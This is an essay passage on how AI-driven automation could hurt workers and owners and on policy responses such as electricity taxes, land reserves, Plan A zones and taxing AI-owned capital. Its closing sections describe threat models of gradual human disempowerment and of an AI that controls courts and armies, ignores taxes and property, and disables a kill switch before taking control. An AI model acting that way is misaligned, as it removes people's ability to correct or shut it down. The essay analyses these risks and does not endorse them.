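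Governments could also tax the electricity AI uses, which Growiec and colleagues note would be easy to measure with existing meters. A tax of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would have raised about $49 billion from data centres in 2025, or $6 for each person in the world. Data centres would have to use about 260 times as much electricity for the same tax to cover a healthy diet for everyone.

### Limits on what AI may use

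A law can also keep AI's owners from bidding on some land. In the valley with ten fields, ten farmers could pay between $100 and $1,000 a year, and AI companies could pay up to $100,000. If the law reserves seven fields for farming, the farmers compete only with one another for those fields, which rent for a little above $300. AI companies can still bid for the other three.

The law would need strong defenders, because each landlord with a reserved field could earn almost $100,000 more a year without it. Landlords and AI companies would both want it repealed, and they would gain more from repeal as AI became more productive. Countries would also worry about falling behind rivals without such limits, which is a bigger obstacle than they face with today's local restrictions on data centres.

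Growiec and colleagues describe an international version called Plan A, by Larsen and colleagues. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones, cap the production of robots and compute, and auction permits to build them. The auctions would fund a dividend for citizens. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the cap would still let the economy double every year. If energy use also doubled every year, waste heat would start to warm the Earth noticeably within about six years. The zone boundaries would therefore matter more to farmers than the cap.

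Governments could instead slow automation so that employers continued to need people. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that a tax-funded basic income would be a better remedy. They also estimate that automation in the United States is currently too slow for capital to end up with all the income. But their comparison covers economic effects and leaves out the leverage workers would keep if employers still needed them. A slower transition might be worth some lost output if it made a later government less able to cancel the payments.

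### If the owners lose control too

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that human owners would become as unnecessary as their workers. AI would run the companies, and shareholders, who would have no army, would rely on the government to enforce their legal claims. In a war, the government might seize their factories. Governments now hesitate to do this partly because managers and engineers work less hard if they expect to lose what they earn, but AI managers would work just as hard.

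AI would take over decisions from government officials next. A government that waits for people to approve each decision reacts more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, so each government has a reason to hand more decisions to AI. The essay predicts that people would end up with ceremonial roles at most.

The first step is doubtful, because rich people often have close ties to the government and could use them long before a war. The second step depends on rivalry between governments. If all governments kept people in charge, and could check that the others did too, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

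Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone plotting to seize it, as companies and governments handed decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. AI systems might also come to own more of the capital. Suppose people start with 90% of it and AI systems with 10%, and both earn a 20% return each year. If the AI systems reinvest all their income while people spend a quarter of theirs, people will own 52% of the capital after 50 years and 11% after 100. They would be very rich by today's standards but could afford a shrinking share of the land.

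Korinek and Lockwood work out how a government should tax an AI that owns all the capital. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If the AI's capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, people receive 4.8 and the AI keeps 115.2. A 10% tax would give them 12 in the first year, but the capital would grow more slowly, and after 15 years they would receive less each year than under the 4% tax.

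The AI in this model pays whatever the government asks. An AI that also controlled the courts and the army could refuse, and Growiec and colleagues accept that redistribution policies would then be irrelevant. Such an AI could cancel a basic income or empty a public fund. Shares and land titles would have value only if it chose to honour them, and it would obey limits on its use of land only if it wanted to. People could use a kill switch without a court, but the AI would have good reason to disable it before taking control.

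Former owners and former workers would then be in the same position, living on whatever the AI systems gave them.
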